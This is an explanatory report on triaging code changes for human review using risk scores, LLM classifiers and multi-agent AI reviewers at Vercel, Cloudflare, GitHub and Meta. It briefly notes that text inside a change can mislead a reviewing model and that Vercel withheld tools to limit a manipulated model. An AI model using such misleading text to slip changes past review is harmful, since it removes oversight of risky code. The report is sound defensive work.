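| Code-level only | 0.809 |
| Change-level only | 0.565 |
| Qualitative only | 0.743 |

Kurup and colleagues conclude that complex code is a better sign of risk than a large edit. The low score for change-level features alone supports this, but removing one group of features changed the score by no more than it varied between test rounds, about 0.07. The code-level features may also help the classifier recognise particular files. It would then partly be learning which files had caused incidents, much like Meta's regression.

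The study also tested language models as judges of risk. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, received the change, its description, the extracted features and six labelled examples. On the Prime Video data, its recall of 0.779 was close to XGBoost's. Its precision was 0.157, so more than five of every six changes it marked as risky were harmless. Sonnet 4.5 did better than Sonnet 3.7 and has since been superseded, so newer models may have narrowed the gap with XGBoost further.

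### When AI writes the code

A score is useful only while the patterns in past changes still hold. Abreu and colleagues warn that their models may get worse over time without retraining, and AI coding tools could speed this up by changing what the familiar measures mean.

Changes at Meta have been getting much longer, and size raises the score. If an AI tool had written a longer test for the free-delivery change, making it 38 lines instead of 19, its score in the worked example would rise from 1.5% to 1.9%, although the extra lines might add no danger. Author experience can lower the score. A developer who has landed 100 changes to the same files with an agent's help, but read few of them closely, is scored like someone who knows the code well. With 100 earlier changes instead of six, the original 19-line version would score 0.5%.

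Models that take text as input may have a similar problem. In Mockus and colleagues' regression, longer test plans were associated with lower risk, presumably because careful developers write longer ones, but an AI tool can write a long test plan for any change. Kurup and colleagues say their features still apply to AI-written code because complexity and style are properties of the code, whoever wrote it. However, those features could become less predictive of harm if AI tools produce tidy code even when the logic is wrong. Their study did not test this, and neither Abreu and colleagues nor Mockus and colleagues measured how quickly a score loses accuracy as more code comes from AI.

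The way an organisation sets its cut-off affects whether anyone notices when new changes start to differ from past ones. Mockus and colleagues scored three to six months of past changes, found the probability that the desired share of them exceeded, and used it as a fixed cut-off for new changes. If changes grow larger, more of them will exceed the cut-off and engineers will complain about the delays. If authors start to look more experienced, fewer changes will exceed it, and there may be no complaints. An organisation that recalculates the cut-off every week to hold back exactly 10% of changes gets no warning in either case, because the queue stays the same length while the share of harmful changes in it falls.

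## Having a language model read the change and classify it

A score trained on incidents needs a long record of them. An organisation without one can write down which kinds of change it considers risky and have a language model classify new changes by those instructions. This prompted classifier takes account of what the code does and gives reasons that an engineer can check. It can also cover harms missing from the incident record. For example, a shop worried about customers opening each other's invoices can instruct the model to mark every change to a permission check as high-risk, even though no such change has caused a recorded incident yet.

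The drawback is that the model's stated confidence is not calculated from past outcomes. When a regression gives a change a 1.5% chance of causing harm, it calculates that figure from how often similar changes caused harm before. A prompted model can also write "1.5%", but changes that receive that figure might cause harm ten times as often. Checking this would require the incident records that the organisation lacks. Kurup and colleagues had such records at Prime Video, and most of the changes that their best prompted model marked as risky were harmless.

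### Vercel's classifier

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a prompted classifier in unusual detail. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs it on the codebase that holds its public website, documentation, sign-up flow and customer dashboards. This codebase receives more than 400 changes a week. Previously, a person had to approve every change, but more than half of the approvals came without a comment. An AI agent now approves and merges 58% of the changes with no human reviewer. Vercel sells this agent, so it has an interest in good results, and it made all the measurements itself.

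The system prompts Gemini, Google's language model, with the edited lines, the title and the author's description, and Gemini labels the change HIGH or LOW risk. HIGH covers authentication (checking who a user is), payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. LOW covers styling and other interface work, tests, documentation, restructured code, and features still switched off. Two fixed rules, one for very large changes and one for protected parts of the codebase, override the model's label.

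Gemini has to fill in four fields in a set order. For the free-delivery change, its answer might look like this (the field names are Vercel's and the contents are invented):

```
{
  "evidenceQuotes": ["+ if order_total > 50"],
  "rationale": "Changes which orders pay a delivery fee",
  "changes": ["`delivery`: orders above 50 ship free",
              "`checkout`: reworded one line"],
  "riskLevel": "HIGH"
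}
```

The order matters because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If the risk level came first, the model would choose a label and then write a justification for it. When the quotes come first, the label depends partly on lines copied from the change, so a misleading title is less likely to determine it. Software can check that a quoted line occurs in the change, but not that the model quoted the relevant line. If Gemini had quoted only the reworded line on the checkout page, it could have written "text change" as the rationale and LOW as the label.

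The answer above correctly sends the change to a person, but it doesn't mention that the shop stores prices in cents. The model marked the change HIGH because it affects what customers pay. Like the regression, the model would have given the correct version the same rating.

Vercel tuned the classifier to prefer false highs over false lows, because a false high leads to one unnecessary review, while a false low puts risky code into production without a person reading it. However, the model defaults to LOW when it finds no evidence of risk in the code, so a risky change is also rated LOW if the model misses the danger.

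The classifier marks 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as HIGH, compared with 0.4% of documentation changes and 0.2% of styling changes. These figures show how closely the model follows the written policy, not how many changes are harmful, since most changes to security code are harmless. The policy sends every data-integrity and security change to a person, so the remaining 7% and 8% appear to be mistakes, unless Vercel miscategorized some changes in its count. Vercel doesn't report how many of these mistakes were dangerous.

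### Testing the classifier before giving it authority

Vercel introduced the classifier in three phases. In the first, the classifier labelled every change, but its only visible output was an informational entry among the automated checks, and people still reviewed everything. The team compared the labels with its own judgement of the risk and spent about three weeks revising the prompt until the labels were accurate enough. Vercel doesn't say how accurate they had to be.

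A silent phase is easy to run, and its mistakes do no harm because people still review every change marked low-risk. The organisation can also see what reviewers object to in those changes. But three weeks at 400 changes a week gives only about 1,200 changes, of which about 20 would be reverted at Vercel's usual rate of 1.7%. Twenty reverts are enough to expose a badly worded prompt, but too few to estimate how often harmful changes are marked low-risk if this happens rarely. The hypothetical organisation would learn more, since a silent month there would include 100 harmful changes, about 12 of them marked low-risk.

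In the second phase, the agent posted its label and reasons on every change, with a link marked "Incorrect?" for engineers who disagreed. Staff reviewed each complaint and, if the classifier was wrong, added the change to its test set. Complaints like these probably reveal more changes wrongly labeled high risk than wrongly labeled low risk, because an engineer has little reason to dispute a label that will soon let her skip human review.

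In the third stage, enforcement, the agent approved LOW changes, while HIGH changes got a warning and still needed human review. Vercel had decided beforehand to end the experiment if reverts or rollbacks (returning the live site to an earlier version) reached three times their usual rate, or if the team turned against it. For reverts, the limit was 5.1% of changes, or about 14 more reverts a week than usual. Vercel also set a stricter limit of 1% for changes that skipped review.

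Engineers could still ask for a review of a LOW change, and people reviewed 43% of LOW changes. At that rate, at most 57% of all changes could have skipped review, even if every one had been LOW, so the 58% presumably comes from a later period. Vercel reports that reviewers requested changes on only 0.9% of LOW changes, and takes this as a sign that engineers agree with the classifier. However, people did not review most LOW changes, and 70% of the voluntary reviews contained no comment.

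### Cloudflare's specialist reviewers

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses a group of models to look for faults, while Vercel's classifier needs only a short answer from one model. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), the company first gave a single model the edited lines and asked it to find bugs. The model returned many vague suggestions and invented errors, including advice to add error handling to functions that already had it.

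Cloudflare now uses up to seven specialist reviewers, each with its own instructions. They cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, the company's engineering standards, and the instruction files that coding agents rely on. The instructions also list what to ignore. The security reviewer, for example, must report missing checks on untrusted input but ignore theoretical risks with unlikely preconditions. Each specialist grades its findings as "critical", "warning" or "suggestion".

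A coordinator, which runs on a more capable model, then merges duplicates and drops findings that look speculative or wrong, opening the source code when it is unsure. A fixed rubric turns the remaining findings into a decision:

| Findings | Decision |
|---|---|
| None, or only trivial suggestions | Approve |
| Other suggestions, or some warnings but no risk to production | Approve with comments |
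| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Withdraw any earlier AI approval |
| Any critical finding or danger to production | Block the merge |

Cloudflare deliberately leans towards approval, while Vercel prefers the opposite. Cloudflare's approach is less risky because it does not treat the system as a replacement for human review.

The system also sorts changes into three risk tiers, which determine how many AI reviewers each change gets. A change of up to 10 lines gets one general reviewer and the coordinator, and one of up to 100 lines gets a few more. Larger changes get all the specialists, as does any change to files whose names suggest security. The free-delivery change, at 19 lines, would fall in the middle tier. These rules are quick and predictable, but they don't consider what the code does. If a developer removed the two lines that stop customers from opening each other's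 invoices, and the file's name didn't suggest security, the change would land in the lowest tier and no security specialist would see it.

Over 30 days in March and April 2026, Cloudflare's system reviewed 48,095 changes an average of 2.7 times each. The median review took under four minutes and cost 98 cents. Reviews produced an average of 1.2 findings, and engineers overrode the system on 0.6% of changes. Cloudflare describes the system's accuracy as impressive but doesn't publish the share of findings that were correct or the share of bugs the reviewers missed.

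### How many bugs AI reviewers find

Measuring missed bugs requires a set of changes whose bugs are already known. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) introduced a public benchmark of this kind for GitHub. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) reports that it contains 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories in 19 programming languages, with a smaller share of tiny changes than GitHub receives. GitHub collected possible bugs from human reviewers, later fixes, analysis tools and AI models, merged the duplicates, and checked the rest against a common standard. The main measure is recall on these known bugs.

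Later in 2026, GitHub used the benchmark to test OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, the two models together found 66.2% of the critical bugs on a budget of $3 per review, while the best single-model setup found 61.3%. With only 219 changes, the difference of about five percentage points may be just a few bugs.

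Even the better arrangement therefore missed about a third of the known critical bugs. The true share could be higher, because the reference set leaves out bugs that no person, tool or model has found. The set also includes bugs that AI models found, which probably favours AI reviewers because they are likely to find the same ones again.

GitHub's Copilot code review offers three levels of effort. GitHub tested the first two on 1.4 million pull requests and the third, Max, on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, so the results are only roughly comparable.

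| Level | Reviewers | Issues caught (GitHub's estimate) | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four, filtered by vote | 57% | About 4 minutes | $0.19 |
| Balanced | Three, plus one that checks their findings | 61% | About 4 minutes | $1.18 |
| Max | Eight from three models, plus one that checks and combines | 67% | 12 minutes | $7.90 |

Max costs about 40 times as much as Lite and catches ten percentage points more, so using it on every change makes little sense if most are routine. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) describes an Adaptive setting that picks the level based on a change's complexity and risk. For example, it might use Lite for a documentation update and Max for a change to authentication.

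Recall is harder to measure in everyday use than on a benchmark. In an earlier live test of Lite, GitHub based recall on how much human review was still needed after the AI review, according to Help Net Security. By this measure, an AI reviewer would look better wherever people review less carefully, which He and colleagues found to be increasingly common.

### Finding bugs is different from judging risk

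A bug finder looks for code that does the wrong thing, while a risk classifier estimates how much damage a change could do if it contains a mistake. A misspelt error message is a bug in a low-risk change. A rewrite of the card-payment code is high-risk even if every line is correct.

Approving every change in which an AI reviewer finds nothing serious would rely entirely on the first skill. If the reviewer caught 66% of harmful changes, as the two models did with critical bugs, 34 of the hypothetical organisation's 100 harmful changes would land each month without a person reading them, instead of 12.

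A clean review lowers the probability of harm but not the size of the loss. The shop's payments change had a 1% chance of causing a loss of €200,000. Suppose a reviewer that catches 66% of harmful changes and never raises a false alarm finds nothing wrong with it. The chance of harm falls to about 0.34%, and the expected loss falls from €2,000 to about €680. That is still nearly seven times the expected loss from the unreviewed styling change.

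Some products judge whether a change is correct separately from how risky it is. Greptile, a company that sells an AI reviewer, approves a change automatically only if it gets a perfect score for being free of bugs and its risk level is no higher than the customer's limit. If the customer sets no limit, any change with a perfect score can pass, including changes to billing or authentication. Greptile recommends setting a limit straight away.

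Anthropic makes a similar separation for Claude Code, its coding agent. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of a post by Anthropic, several agents look for bugs while a classifier sets the risk level. Low-risk changes need no human approval, medium-risk changes need one and high-risk changes need two. A second classifier can still flag a change for human review when its risk level doesn't require it.

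A risk label can be useful even when the model has found no bug, because it sends a risky change to a person, but that person can still miss the fault. At Vercel, the classifier marked a change to the site's redirects as HIGH. A person reviewed and approved the change, and it caused an incident.

### Missing context and unstable answers

The edited lines often don't contain the information needed to judge them. In the shop's case, the model would have to open another file to learn that prices are in cents. Vercel gave its classifier no access to files or tools, so that a manipulated model could do little damage. OpenAI trained a dedicated code reviewer and found that letting it search the whole repository and run code improved both recall and precision. An organisation could keep the restricted classifier for the risk label and give file access only to the models that look for bugs.

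More context also prevents false alarms. In an example from GitHub, one AI reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, and a second dropped the warning after finding a file that already handled the problem. Some of the relevant code may be in another repository. Cloudflare says, for example, that its AI reviewers can point out a change to an interface that three other systems use, but can't confirm that all three have been updated. GitHub has begun to let Copilot read related repositories, at first only public ones.

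A language model can also give different answers to the same question. GitHub runs several reviewers on one change because separate runs of the same model can find different bugs. Lite then publishes a finding only when enough reviewers agree, which reduces false alarms but can discard a real bug that only one reviewer noticed.

When a classifier assesses a change more than once, the rule for combining its labels affects how often harmful changes get through. Suppose it marks a harmful change as HIGH nine times out of ten, and runs again each time the author revises the change. If the runs err independently, after three runs the change has a 27% chance of getting through when a single LOW is enough for approval, but a 0.1% chance when a single HIGH sends it to a person. Repeated runs are common in practice. Vercel's figures of $0.054 per assessment and $51 a week imply about 940 assessments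 a week, or roughly two for each change.

Text inside a change can mislead a model, by accident or on purpose, so the author's description should never be enough to get the change approved.

### When the author and the reviewer are both AI

If the model misunderstands the code in the same way every time, its errors are not independent. The shop's developer made the same mistake about cents in her code and in her test, so the test passed. A language model that reviews code it wrote may also repeat its own mistake. Inc. Russia reports that in a 2026 LeadDev survey of 377 software professionals, about 47% said their companies have AI agents check code that the same systems wrote.

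One remedy is to have a model from a different company review the code. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet wrote code and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reviewed it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, the pair closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet alone and Anthropic's larger model, Opus. On long tasks involving at least three files, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone. In one case, GPT-5.4 found that three files still read a stored value that the new code had stopped writing.

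The comparison is with Sonnet alone, so some of the gain may come from having any second reader, even another copy of Sonnet. GitHub's later test on ReviewBench is more informative because it held the budget fixed. Two models from different developers still found more critical bugs than the best setup using one model. Neither test measures how often a model approves its own mistake.

The ReviewBench result also suggests that models from different developers miss many of the same bugs. If the two models had missed bugs independently, each would have needed to find only about 42% of the critical bugs for the pair to find 66.2%. GitHub's cheapest level caught an estimated 57% of issues for 19 cents, so two leading models costing $3 together should each have found more than 42%. This argument is rough because the 57% comes from a different test and the final filtering may have removed some real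 bugs. The models may miss the same bugs because those bugs are hard for any reviewer to find, human or AI. Either way, an organisation that multiplied two models' miss rates together would underestimate its false lows.

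## Setting the rules and the threshold for human review

An organisation with a risk score and an AI reviewer still needs rules that turn their output into a decision about who reads a change. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Send every change that touches a protected area to a person.
2. Approve changes that demonstrably leave the program's behaviour as it was.
3. Score the remaining changes and have the AI reviewer read them.
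4. Send a change to a person if its probability of harm is above a threshold or the AI reviewer finds a serious fault.
5. Cap the number of changes that can land unread in a day.

### Areas that always need a person

North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, describes a list of protected areas at Rewind, a company that backs up other businesses' data. The list covers authentication, authorisation, passwords and other secrets, encryption, and anything that changes who may approve future changes. Without that last item, one change could loosen the rules and a later one could be approved under them. The dangerous files differ between repositories, so Rewind had an AI model scan each repository and propose a list. Engineers then removed what didn't fit and added what the model had missed. Rewind's AI reviewer doesn't review changes of more than about 10,000 lines.

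With cubic's *Auto-approval*, a feature of a commercial AI reviewer, one protected file blocks approval of the whole change. Greptile checks both the old and the new location of a moved file, so a developer can't avoid the rules by moving a protected file first. It also reads the rules from the branch the change will merge into, so a developer can't loosen them within the same change.

A list of files misses dangerous code in files that look ordinary, and the shop's check on who can open an invoice might be in one of them. Rules about the content of a change can help catch such code. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR rejects human-written changes that contain certain phrases and excludes some code for legal reasons. The shop could block automatic approval of any change that mentions the permission-check function by name.

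The fixed rules should also take precedence over the model. PostHog's *Stop being the code review bottleneck* describes an approval agent whose language model can make the rules stricter for a particular change but never looser. A model that misreads a change to login code therefore can't override the rules and approve it. The agent also "fails closed", meaning it doesn't approve a change if a check breaks.

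Putting protected areas first means a person has to read even a harmless rename in the payments code. That wastes a few minutes, but it protects the code where bugs would do the most harm from mistakes in the next step.

### Changes that leave behaviour as it was

Some edits change a program's text but not what it does. *Last Diff Analyzer* (Wang, Welc and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that Uber built to recognise such edits in Go and Java. It accepts new formatting, renamed variables and functions, and "constant extraction", which replaces a value written directly in the code with a named constant.

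The tool compares two revisions of the same change. Suppose a colleague spots the fault in the free-delivery change and the developer corrects 50 to 5,000. The colleague approves this revision. The developer then renames the variable `order_total` to `total_cents` and moves the 5,000 into a constant called `FREE_DELIVERY_MIN`. Someone would normally have to look at the change again. If the shop's code were in Go or Java, the tool could check the new revision as follows:

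1. It takes the changed files from the approved revision and from the new one, together with a list of how each differs from the main codebase.
2. It translates both sets of files into a common representation of the program's structure, which is the same for Go and Java.
3. It compares the two structures. The rename is harmless if every use of the new name refers to the same variable as before, and the constant is harmless if it holds the same value as the number it replaced.
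4. It returns "approve", "reject" or "failure". After a rejection or a failure, a person has to approve the change as usual.

If the developer had mistyped the constant as 500, the values would differ and the tool should reject the revision. But if the approved revision had still contained the original, mistaken 50, the tool would pass new code that copied it, because the comparison shows only that the new code does the same as the old.

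According to Uber's public *Last Diff Analyzer* repository, the tool accepts only changes to comments in several other kinds of file, including database queries and configuration files. It also has a logging setting, which presumably lets it ignore edits to the messages a program records about its own work. Such edits are usually harmless, but one that writes card numbers to a log is a serious privacy fault, so an organisation should decide what counts as behaviour before switching the setting on.

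No program can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same, so a tool like this has to reject some harmless edits. Wang and colleagues report that it approves about 15% of the revisions it analyses each week. When a colleague has approved the earlier revision, somebody has read the change once, so this doesn't mean that 15% of Uber's changes go unread. Uber also skips some expensive tests for approved revisions, which cut the number of servers running those tests by 13.5%. Skipping them adds risk, because a change the tool approved by mistake would miss both human review and those tests.

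Tests can also compare behaviour. If a test gives different results before and after a change, behaviour has changed, but matching results don't rule out a difference because the tests may have missed the case that matters. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, 2026) presents a tool that uses generated code and tests to distinguish changes that alter behaviour from those that don't. On 183 changes to Java projects, it was right about 76% of the time, and every change it identified as altering behaviour did so. The errors, about 44 changes, must then be mostly or entirely changes that altered behaviour without the tool detecting it. If automatic approval relied on the tool, such changes could be approved without human review.

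When a program makes edits in bulk, an organisation can check the program instead of each edit. Google's *Large-Scale Changes* explains that one update may need edits in hundreds of thousands of places, and that most such updates have almost no effect on what the software does. At Meta, engineers approve some of these programs once, and RADAR then accepts their output without an AI review of each change. Meta allows this only when fixed rules determine every edit. Edits written by a language model can vary from file to file, so each one goes through the score and the AI reviewer.

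### When a review is worth its cost

The changes left after the first two steps need a threshold. Let p be the probability that a change causes harm if nobody reads it, L the loss if it does, q the chance that a reviewer catches the fault, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, the organisation pays c and still loses (1 − q)pL on average, because reviewers miss some faults. The review is worth its cost when

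p × q × L > c, or equivalently p > c / (qL)

Suppose the hypothetical organisation loses $50,000 on average when a harmful change gets through, its reviewers catch 45% of the harmful changes they see, and a review costs $60 of an engineer's time. A person should then review any change whose chance of causing harm is above 60 / (0.45 × 50,000), which is about 0.27%, or 1 in 375.

The value of p should reflect the checks that the change has already passed. A clean AI review lowers it, and tests and a staged release lower either p or L. The threshold also moves in proportion to the loss, which differs enormously between areas:

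| Area (invented figures) | Loss if harm occurs | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report | $500 | 27% |
| Product page styling | $5,000 | 2.7% |
| Average change | $50,000 | 0.27% |
| Payments | $200,000 | 0.067% |
| Access to customer data | $2,000,000 | 0.0067% |

The changes that the organisation approves automatically have an average 0.2% chance of causing harm. Reviewing one of them would save $45 on average, less than the $60 it costs. If the same change were in the payments code, a review would save $180. With a single threshold for the whole codebase, people would read too many styling changes and too few payments changes. When a change touches several areas, it is safest to use the largest loss among them. *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, a post by the marketing-software company Customer.io, describes a similar rule, which classifies such a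 change by its highest-risk area.

The last row of the table helps explain why some areas belong on the protected list. To show with 95% confidence that a group of changes causes harm less than 0.0067% of the time, an organisation would need about 45,000 of them with none harmful. The hypothetical organisation takes more than four months to land that many changes of every kind. It can't verify a score at that level of risk, so it should send all changes in these areas to a person.

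Even near the average, the threshold depends on guesses. Review also keeps code understandable and spreads knowledge of it. If the organisation values those benefits at $20 a change, the threshold falls to about 0.18%, which makes the average low-risk change just worth reviewing. The 6,000 changes also vary around the 0.2% average, with some probably well above the threshold and others far below it.

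The formula sends fewer changes to human reviewers when they are careless. If their catch rate fell from 45% to 20%, the threshold would rise to 0.6%. The arithmetic is correct, but an organisation in this position should find out why its reviewers miss so much before it raises the threshold.

### When triage reduces the number of escapes

The threshold calculation uses a fixed catch rate, but whether triage makes the organisation safer depends on how much that rate improves when reviewers have fewer changes to read.

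Suppose people originally review all 10,000 changes and catch 40% of the harmful ones, so that 60 of the 100 escape. Under triage, 12 escape because nobody reads them. Reviewers see the other 88 and miss a share of 1 − q, so the total number of escapes is

12 + 88 × (1 − q)

This is less than 60 only if q exceeds 40 / 88, or about 45.5%.

| Catch rate on the 88 | Stopped by reviewers | Missed by reviewers | Total escaping, with the 12 |
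|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2 | 52.8 | 64.8 |
| 45.5% | 40 | 48 | 60 |
| 50% | 44 | 44 | 56 |
| 60% | 52.8 | 35.2 | 47.2 |

If reviewers read as before, triage lets through about five more harmful changes a month. For triage to reduce escapes, reviewers have to use the time it saves to read the remaining changes better. How much better depends on how many harmful changes are marked low-risk. If triage relied on a clean AI review alone, 34 harmful changes would go unread, as calculated earlier, and reviewers would have to catch 61% of the rest to make up for them.

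Triage can still save money when it lets more faults through. If the catch rate stays at 40%, the 4.8 extra escapes cost $240,000 a month, while skipping 6,000 reviews at $60 each saves $360,000. But if reviewing a low-risk change costs less than $40, triage loses money. An organisation might reasonably accept more escapes for a large saving, as long as it doesn't present this as a safety improvement.

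Organisations can easily overestimate how much time triage frees. If the 6,000 low-risk changes used to take up a third of all reviewing time, reviewers could spend 50% more time on each of the others, but only if managers don't use the freed time to ask for more new code. When Meta (2022) set out to speed up reviews, it worried that reviewers would start approving changes without reading them, so it tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time that reviewers spend looking at a change. An organisation that introduces triage could compare this figure before and after for changes of similar risk and size. If it doesn't rise, the freed time has been used for other work. The organisation still has to measure the catch rate if the figure rises, because people can look at a change for longer without noticing more.

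The comparison with 40% may also understate the benefit of triage where the volume of code is growing. If the organisation kept reviewing everything and the extra load cut its catch rate to 30%, triage would need a catch rate of only about 34% to do better.

### Percentile and absolute thresholds

An absolute threshold approves changes whose probability of harm is below a set level, such as 0.27%. A percentile threshold, like those in RADAR, approves a set share of changes, such as the safest 60%, however risky they are. The two can approve the same changes when an organisation first sets them but different changes later.

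Suppose 2,000 of the hypothetical organisation's low-risk changes each have a 0.1% chance of causing harm and the other 4,000 each have a 0.25% chance. This gives the usual 12 harmful changes, and both thresholds approve all 6,000. Then the developers adopt a new coding tool that doubles the risk of every change, and the score correctly reflects the increase.

| | Before | After, percentile threshold | After, absolute threshold |
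|---|---|---|---|
| Approved without a person | 6,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful changes among them | 12 | 24 | 4 |
| Sent to a person | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Harmful changes among them | 88 | 176 | 196 |

If the organisation recalculates the percentile threshold from current changes, twice as many harmful changes get through unread, and managers can't tell from the length of the queue. The absolute threshold keeps that number low but doubles the reviewers' work. Reviewers may respond by reading less carefully, which would undo some of the benefit, but managers can at least see from the suddenly longer queue that something has changed.

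A percentile threshold works without calibrated scores and gives reviewers a predictable workload. An organisation with calibrated scores could combine it with an absolute threshold and approve a change only if its predicted risk is below 0.27% and it is among the safest 60%. Then more changes go to people when risk rises, and a fall in predicted risk doesn't let many more changes through before anyone has checked that the fall is real.

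Neither kind of threshold helps if the scores don't reflect the increase. Both would let through the same 6,000 changes, which now include 24 harmful ones. The organisation would have to discover this from what happens to the changes after they land.

### Splitting work into small changes

A threshold applied to each change separately can also miss risky work that a developer splits into smaller changes. Suppose a developer edits 400 lines across ten files with no earlier incidents, and she has changed those files 12 times before. Under the invented regression used earlier for the free-delivery change, the work scores 1.4% as a single change and goes to a person. If she instead submits ten changes of 40 lines and one file each, and has the same experience with each file, every change scores about 0.25%. All ten fall below the threshold and merge without human review, although the finished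 code is identical.

She may not be trying to avoid review. Many teams tell developers to keep changes small, and a coding agent may have the same instruction. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* argues that small changes make problems easier to catch and undo while the details are still fresh. Splitting the work may well reduce the expected loss if the developer lands the ten pieces over several days and watches each one in production. If they all land within an hour, the split changes the score but little else.

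Part of the problem is that the formula assumes every review costs $60. Ten separate reviews would cost $600 and save a total of about $320 on average, so none of them seems worthwhile. But a 40-line change takes less time to read than a 400-line one, and someone reading all ten together would have to work out their purpose only once. That combined review would be worth doing if it cost no more than about $320.

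As a remedy, the software could group changes that belong to the same task and score them as one change, recalculating the score each time another arrives. In this example, the first change lands with a score of 0.25%. The second brings the joined score to 0.40%, so a person reads both, including the one that has already landed. After that review, the software can start a new group. Joining the edits works better here than adding their separate scores, which would total about 2.5% for work that the model scores at 1.4% as a whole.

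Grouping a series also lets the AI reviewer find faults that no single change contains, such as the earlier clash between prices stored in euros and a rule written in cents. But a group's joined score rises as changes are added, and a group that covered everything a team did in a month would always exceed the threshold. It makes sense to group only changes that serve one purpose or could fail together.

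An organisation could also give size less weight. North argues that line count is almost useless for judging risk, since a 12-line change that adds an index to a huge database table can lock the table and stop the service, while 3,000 lines of regenerated code may be harmless. A score based mainly on complexity, which Kurup and colleagues considered a better sign of risk, would probably fall less when developers split their work. North also cites the software company Rootly, which found that splitting an AI agent's work made it harder to review and so dropped its rule that changes must be small.

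### Capping the volume

Low risk scores can also mislead when many changes share a cause. Suppose a coding agent makes the same edit in 500 services, and each change has a 0.2% chance of causing harm. If the risks were independent, about one service would fail. If the edit is either right everywhere or wrong everywhere, there is a 99.8% chance that none fail and a 0.2% chance that all 500 fail together. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, but the organisation might not survive 500 failures at once.

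Rewind has a mild version of this. When it releases a new version of an internal library, dozens of services each get a one-line change to adopt it, and the AI reviewer approves many of these alone. North considers this safe because the real review happened in the library. That is reasonable, but a fault missed in the library's review could reach dozens of services without anyone looking again.

A daily cap limits the damage. Meta caps each set of instructions for its coding agent at between 10 and 2,000 changes a day, with higher caps for sets that have a good safety record. With a cap of ten, the faulty edit would reach ten services if the first failures appeared within a day. Meta also delays landing so that a person can still reject a change.

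The hypothetical organisation approves about 200 changes a day automatically. It could set an overall cap of, say, 250 and send any excess to people until someone finds out why the number rose. Caps help much less with faults that take weeks to surface. If the 500 changes contained a rounding error that nobody noticed for two months, a cap of ten a day would have let all of them through by the fiftieth day.

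## What companies report after letting AI approve low-risk changes

Meta has published results from RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), its system for landing some changes without human review. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes, landed 331,720 of them, and reached 25,000 reviews a day.

### Four paths through RADAR

RADAR applies different checks depending on who or what wrote the change:

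| Author of the change | What Meta vets beforehand | Risk-score cut-off | Does the AI reviewer read each change? | Human review if the change passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with fixed rules | The program | None | No | None |
| Program that uses a language model | The program's configuration | Safest 20% | Yes | None |
| Standing AI task | The task's record over 60 days | Safest 50% for trusted tasks, 20% for others | Yes | None |
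| Person | The author's role and experience | Safest 5% by default | Yes | After landing, or none |

The standing AI tasks run on RACER, Meta's AI tool for routine code maintenance. An engineer writes reusable instructions, called a runbook, for a task such as removing unused code, and RACER carries them out across the codebase. At the time of the study, RACER was landing about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human corrections.

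Meta lets a runbook's changes land without human review only if, over the previous 60 days, the runbook had no incidents, few reverts, few rejections by human reviewers, and a minimum number of landed changes. Two runbooks that make identical edits can therefore be treated differently. Meta also permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that edit sensitive areas.

Requiring that a runbook has caused no incidents probably excludes few dangerous ones. In Meta's earlier test of its risk models, about 0.17% of changes had caused an incident. A runbook with that incident rate would have an 84% chance of causing no incidents in 100 changes. Reverts and rejections are more common than incidents, so they should reveal a bad runbook sooner.

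### The checks in order

An AI-written change has to pass three checks. The first is a set of fixed rules that exclude open-source code, code that falls under American financial-reporting law, and code that needs special reviews. The second is the Diff Risk Score, and the third is the AI reviewer. If the change fails any check, it goes to a person. If it passes all three, it lands after a delay in which a person can still reject it.

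Each organisation within Meta can choose its own cut-offs. One of them, which Adams and colleagues call OrgA, set its cut-off for AI-written changes so loosely that the score made practically no difference. But elsewhere in the paper, OrgA uses the 50% and 20% cut-offs in the table, so it is unclear how many of the landed changes the score had screened.

For a change written by a person, the rules also cover the author, who must be an engineer, a data scientist, or someone who has committed more than ten changes in the past year. The author's work must also have an on-call rotation, with someone on duty to respond if it fails. The change must be finished, no reviewer may have rejected it, and its automated tests must be in an acceptable state. RADAR then checks for forbidden phrases and files before it applies the score and the AI reviewer.

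A change that passes all these checks can land immediately, and a colleague reads it afterwards. Meta calls this deferred review. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, which Adams and colleagues don't specify, and waives the deferred review for changes that meet them. A change's author can always wait for a human reviewer instead, but can't declare the change safe. The software company Ona has the same rule, according to Stark.

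About 26% of changes pass the checks for deferred review. That share is surprisingly high if the default cut-off admits only the safest 5%, so either many organisations chose looser cut-offs or the 26% excludes changes that failed an earlier check. Deferred reviews could also show how often people find faults in changes that RADAR classified as safe, but Adams and colleagues don't report this.

### What the AI reviewer accepts

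Meta's AI reviewer compares each edit with two lists. The safe list includes restructuring that doesn't change behaviour, removal of unused code, formatting, comments and documentation, new tests, new logging, and added protection against errors. The risk list includes bugs, security holes, slow code, large structural changes, and a complexity score of 4 or more. To approve a change, the reviewer must place every edit on the safe list, find nothing from the risk list, and state a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

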